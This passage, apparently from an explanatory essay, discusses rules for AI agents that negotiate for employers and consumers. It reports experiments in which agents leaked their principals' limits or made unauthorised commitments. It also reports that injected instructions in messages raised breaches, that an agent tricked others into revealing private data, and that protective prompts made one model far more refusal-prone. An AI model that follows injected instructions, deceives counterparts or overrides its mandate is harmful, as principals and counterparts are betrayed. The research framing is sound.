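Most of the models were better at respecting the limit than at keeping it secret. In one case, an internet provider's billing desk had offered a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the regulator unless the credit was at least $145, and the deal closed at $145.

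Liu programmed the counterpart to offer exactly an agent's limit whenever the agent revealed it. Real counterparts often don't do this, so the test shows the most harm a disclosure could do. All the models were open, had at most 120 billion parameters, and ran with little or no reasoning. Stronger models might do much better.

The results suggest that a signed mandate needs something outside the model to enforce it. Ordinary code that Liu added to block unauthorised commitments by one of the models removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. It didn't prevent leaks, because it didn't read the messages. The enforcing software would also have to use the latest mandate. In some cases the principal raised the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements that followed satisfied only the old limit.

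Paranoia is also a realistic worry. Protective instructions taken from another benchmark reduced the same model's breaches, but its deal rate fell from 59% to 26%. Too little suspicion is also dangerous. MIT Sloan reports that in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, an agent that tricked others into revealing private information did very well, especially at claiming value.

Agents may need to guard mainly against hidden instructions in messages. In Liu's tests, these raised the share of cases with a breach by 16 percentage points. False deadlines and invented legal or policy caps made no clear difference to how often agents succeeded. A sensible precaution is for agents to weigh a counterpart's claims but never follow instructions in its messages.

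### Never lie, but stay silent where allowed

Suppose the employer's agent may decline to answer a question but may never make a false statement, even one that Rule 4.1 would excuse. It can't invent the company rule or pretend to share the candidate's priorities. It can still refuse to discuss how much it would pay, propose the 42/82 deal, and truthfully say it prefers this deal to a more even one. This restriction protects the candidate's consent but leaves the division of the surplus to bargaining.

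A rule against false statements is the easiest of the possible rules to apply, because the agent needs to know only its own side's facts. But under the lawyers' version, as the State Bar of Arizona's guidance explains it, a lawyer breaks the rule only by actually knowing that a statement is false, so carelessness isn't enough. A language model can make up a company rule without anyone intending a lie. A version for software could instead let the agent state a fact only if its client's records support it.

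The employer could still put a false rule in the records and let an honest agent repeat it. A signed mandate would help if it made the employer vouch for the facts it supplies, because the candidate could then hold the employer responsible for them.

Silence is harder to regulate. Suppose the candidate says they don't need much flexibility because they live five minutes from the office, but the agent knows the office will close in the spring. A lawyer might be allowed to say nothing, but an agent that stayed silent would be profiting from a belief it knows is false. A stricter rule would require the agent to correct the candidate or say that it can't discuss the office. The second answer gives a hint, though a weak one if the agent refuses to discuss future plans in every negotiation.

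An agent can arguably refuse to bluff and still be loyal to its client, even where a human lawyer could bluff, because the tactic seems to be worth little. In Zhu and colleagues' contests between models, agents that lied more got only a slightly larger share of the surplus. The client can also decide in advance whether to accept that loss, but an agent that hides the restriction from its client is harder to defend.

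An honest agent can negotiate safely with liars if it doesn't believe everything they tell it. It can test a claimed priority by offering a choice of two packages, ask for proof of a rival offer, and refuse to make concessions in return for claims nobody can check.

### Give the counterpart's points some weight

An honest agent will still choose 42/82 over 70/70 if it counts only the employer's points. To change that, its designer could have it count the candidate's points too, multiplied by some weight *w*. It would then look for the deal that maximises

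employer's points + *w* × candidate's points

without leaving either side below its walk-away value of 40.

For each tenth of the flexibility that the employer gives up, it loses 3 points and the candidate gains 7. The agent gives it up only if 7*w* is more than 3, which means *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. For each tenth of the salary range, the employer loses 7 points and the candidate gains 3, so the agent gives that up only if *w* is above 7/3, or about 2.33.

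| Weight on the candidate's points | Candidate | Employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 83 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 |
| 2.5 | 83 | 40 |

A weight of 0.4 doesn't improve the candidate's deal, so a company could truthfully advertise that its agent gives weight to the other side's interests and still get the same deal as with an agent that gives them none. A slightly higher weight gains the candidate 30 points. The designer doesn't have to choose the weight very precisely, because any value from just above 3/7 to just below 7/3 gives 70/70.

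But the 70/70 result looks fair partly because of this example's numbers. Suppose the candidate put 35 points on flexibility and 65 on salary. An agent that counted both sides' points equally would give up the flexibility and keep nearly all the salary, leaving the candidate with 40 points and the employer with about 65. Giving the candidate's points equal weight maximises joint value, but the candidate may still get none of the surplus.

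The agent also has to learn the candidate's priorities, which the candidate can misreport. An agent that gives the counterpart's points more weight than its own principal's is much easier to exploit this way. Suppose the agent multiplies the candidate's points by 1.5, and the candidate falsely claims to care equally about the two issues. The agent then values the salary range at 1.5 × 50 = 75 for the candidate, while the employer would lose only 70, so it gives up salary until the employer is down to 40 points. The candidate ends up with 83 points instead of 70. With a weight of 1, the same lie gains nothing, because the agent values the salary range at only 50 for the candidate, less than the 70 the employer would lose.

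Even a weight of 1 is unsafe if the candidate can inflate its scores by claiming that everything matters three times as much. The agent can prevent this by limiting each side to 100 points, but then it ignores real differences in need.

The employer's walk-away value has to be a separate, fixed limit. An agent that only added up both sides' points at equal weight would prefer a deal worth 100 to the candidate and nothing to the employer over no deal, which is worth 40 to each.

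This rule is harder to reconcile with loyalty than a ban on lying. Moving from 40/83 to 70/70 lowers the employer's score by about 13 points. If a developer secretly builds in the weight, the employer loses those points to someone else's idea of fairness, much as Riedl and Desai's shopper paid for the provider's deal with a seller. If the employer chooses the weight, the agent is carrying out the employer's wishes. An employer might well choose 70/70, since a new employee who later discovers how little they were offered may leave.

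Project Swap gives some evidence that an agent can be considerate with little loss to its client. 凤凰网 reports that some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone could take one home. The ruthless agents still gained very little. An employer could lose much more by being considerate about salary, though a large loss may be easier for a company to bear than for a candidate.

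### Refuse deals below a fairness floor

A designer could instead set a minimum for the counterpart and let the agent bargain hard above it. If the agent knows the candidate's true points and gets the best deal the floor allows, the results are:

| Lowest score allowed for the candidate | Candidate | Employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the walk-away value | 40 | 83 |
| 50, as in the even split | 50 | 79 |
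| 60 | 60 | 74 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 |

A floor of 50 raises the candidate's score by 10 points and lowers the employer's by only about 4. The employer loses little because the agent meets the floor by giving up flexibility, which the candidate values more than the employer does. Unlike a small weight, a small floor always has some effect if it is above the candidate's walk-away value.

Someone still has to choose the floor, and different benchmarks of fairness give different numbers. The agent also has to know how the candidate scores each deal. If the employer cares mostly about salary and the candidate pretends to as well, a floor of 50 reported points can leave the candidate with about 79 real points and the employer with only 50.

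A floor based on facts that neither side controls is harder to cheat. For example, the agent might refuse to offer less than the going rate for similar jobs in the same city. It could follow this rule without knowing the candidate's private scores, but comparing pay can't show whether the candidate is giving up too much flexibility.

A floor can also stop a deal that both sides want. One solution is to require a warning instead of banning deals below the floor. Before accepting such a deal, the employer's agent would have to tell the candidate that the offer is below the usual range and give them a day to think. This seems better than a ban when the candidate understands the terms and has a reason to accept them. It works less well when the candidate is accepting under pressure, such as from a visa that expires that night.

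The duty of loyalty has limits. Riedl and Desai point out that a principal's authority never overrides the law, so an agent that refuses to offer less than the legal minimum wage isn't betraying the employer. Rival employers have to follow the same law. But a wage floor that one developer adds on its own may send customers to a competitor without one, so the employer should know about it before hiring the agent.

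The two agents can't both set very high floors for each other. If each refuses to let the other side get fewer than 71 points, no deal in the job offer satisfies both. A floor of 60 on each side leaves plenty of room for a deal.

### A neutral that hears both sides

Under all three rules, an agent still can't be sure the other side is telling the truth about its priorities. A neutral intermediary could collect both sides' priorities in confidence and propose a package, as One Accord did, or wait until they have agreed and then look for improvements to the deal.

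In the job offer, the neutral could find the 70/70 package from the priorities alone, without knowing either side's walk-away value. It could send the package to both sides and announce a deal only if both accepted in private. A candidate who refused would never learn whether the employer would have signed.

But the parties can still lie to the mediator. According to Ezel's summary, an American Bar Association opinion also applies Rule 4.1 to mediation in which the mediator shuttles between separated parties. That rule ordinarily excuses false claims about what a party would accept, so an AI mediator should expect some bluffing.

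In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested whether agents would report honestly under rules that reward honesty. Three bidders competed in a sealed auction for an item they valued at, say, 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is 65 if everyone bids honestly. Because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, they can't do better than bidding their true value.

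The best bidder won all 30 auctions with each of two open Llama models from Meta. One model's winning bid was exactly 90 every time, while the other's was 90 only once. Checking only who won would have missed this difference. The results also show that a model may not bid honestly even when the procedure makes honesty its best strategy. A mediator between two parties has an even harder task, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out a procedure that secures honest reports and every worthwhile sale without outside money.

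Albayaydh and Zhao also put a checking program between two negotiating agents. It blocks messages that break agreed rules, such as an offer made after the deadline, and flags an offer that is worse for its sender than the last one. It doesn't learn the agents' priorities or suggest a deal. They ran 30 negotiations per condition on a two-issue trade much like the job offer, in which splitting both issues evenly yields 75% of the largest joint value.

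| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free conversation | 75% | 76% |
| Fixed message format | 76% | 84% |
| Fixed format with the checking program | 78% | 83% |

(These are averages over the completed deals.)

In free conversation, these small models did about as well as if they had split everything evenly. The fixed format clearly helped Llama 4 Scout. The checking program made results more consistent for both models but barely changed the averages. In a third task, three agents had to divide up work and reached agreement in only one of 24 attempts, partly because of problems with the task's design. We can't infer much from these small models about how current ones would perform, or anything about whether people would trust an AI mediator with their secrets.

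A service meant to be neutral may still favour one side in the division, even if both sides report honestly to it. An employer may use the same service for hundreds of hires while the candidate uses it once. If the employer pays, the service has a reason to choose a package that favours the employer from the many that would improve on the even split. A published rule for choosing the package would help, especially if an outside auditor could check that the service follows it.

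### Competing with agents that have no scruples

An agent that follows strict rules may lose business to one that doesn't. A good reputation could make following the rules profitable, but this incentive is stronger for honesty than for fair division. If an employer's agent invents a company rule, the new employee may discover the lie in the first week and tell others, but a candidate who got 42 points may never find out that 70 was possible. A company whose name is attached to thousands of negotiations also has more to lose from exposure than someone selling one used car.

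Agents can check some claims, such as a company policy or a rival offer, against a written record. Both agents could require a copy, with private details removed, before conceding anything because of such a claim. They can't check a claimed priority this way because it leaves no such record.

Shared standards deal with the competition more directly, because if every provider's agent must refuse to invent facts, an employer can't switch to one that invents them. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need certification like a human broker's licence.

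A useful certification exam for negotiating agents would have to test both loyalty to the principal and honesty toward the counterpart. Counting deals isn't enough, because 48% of the agreements across all the models in Liu's benchmark involved at least one breach of duty to the principal. The benchmark's measure of success doesn't cover false statements to the counterpart, so an agent that represented its principal faithfully could score well even if it lied to the other side.

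It should also apply to a particular version of the model and its instructions. The two Llama models in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction behaved very differently under the same rules, and a provider can replace a model overnight. Retesting after each update would cost much less than retraining thousands of human brokers.

### Telling people they face a machine

Some laws already require that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity to encourage a sale. Clear disclosure is enough to comply. A job negotiation probably falls outside this law, because the candidate isn't buying anything. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI,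 unless this is obvious.

A notice that the candidate is negotiating with a machine would be more useful if it also explained how the machine will bargain. It could read, "This agent represents the employer. It will not state false facts, and it will not tell you the most the employer would pay."

Agents that represent consumers may have to identify themselves too. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, interviewed Zach Shefska, who runs CarEdge, a company that uses AI to negotiate for car buyers. Shefska describes a plan by Meta and the AI company Sierra for a shared protocol that would let businesses recognise authorised agents. He accepts that a dealer may check whether an agent represents a buyer, but he thinks a dealer that gives written prices to human shoppers should need a compelling reason to refuse them to an agent. Shefska has a commercial interest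 in this, though his argument also applies to buyers who don't use his company.

Identifying an agent makes it easier to hold its client responsible, but it can expose the client to worse treatment. A dealer that knows which model it faces could look up that model's weaknesses and adjust its tactics. An agent should therefore say whom it represents and prove it has authority to negotiate, but it should not have to name the model it runs on.
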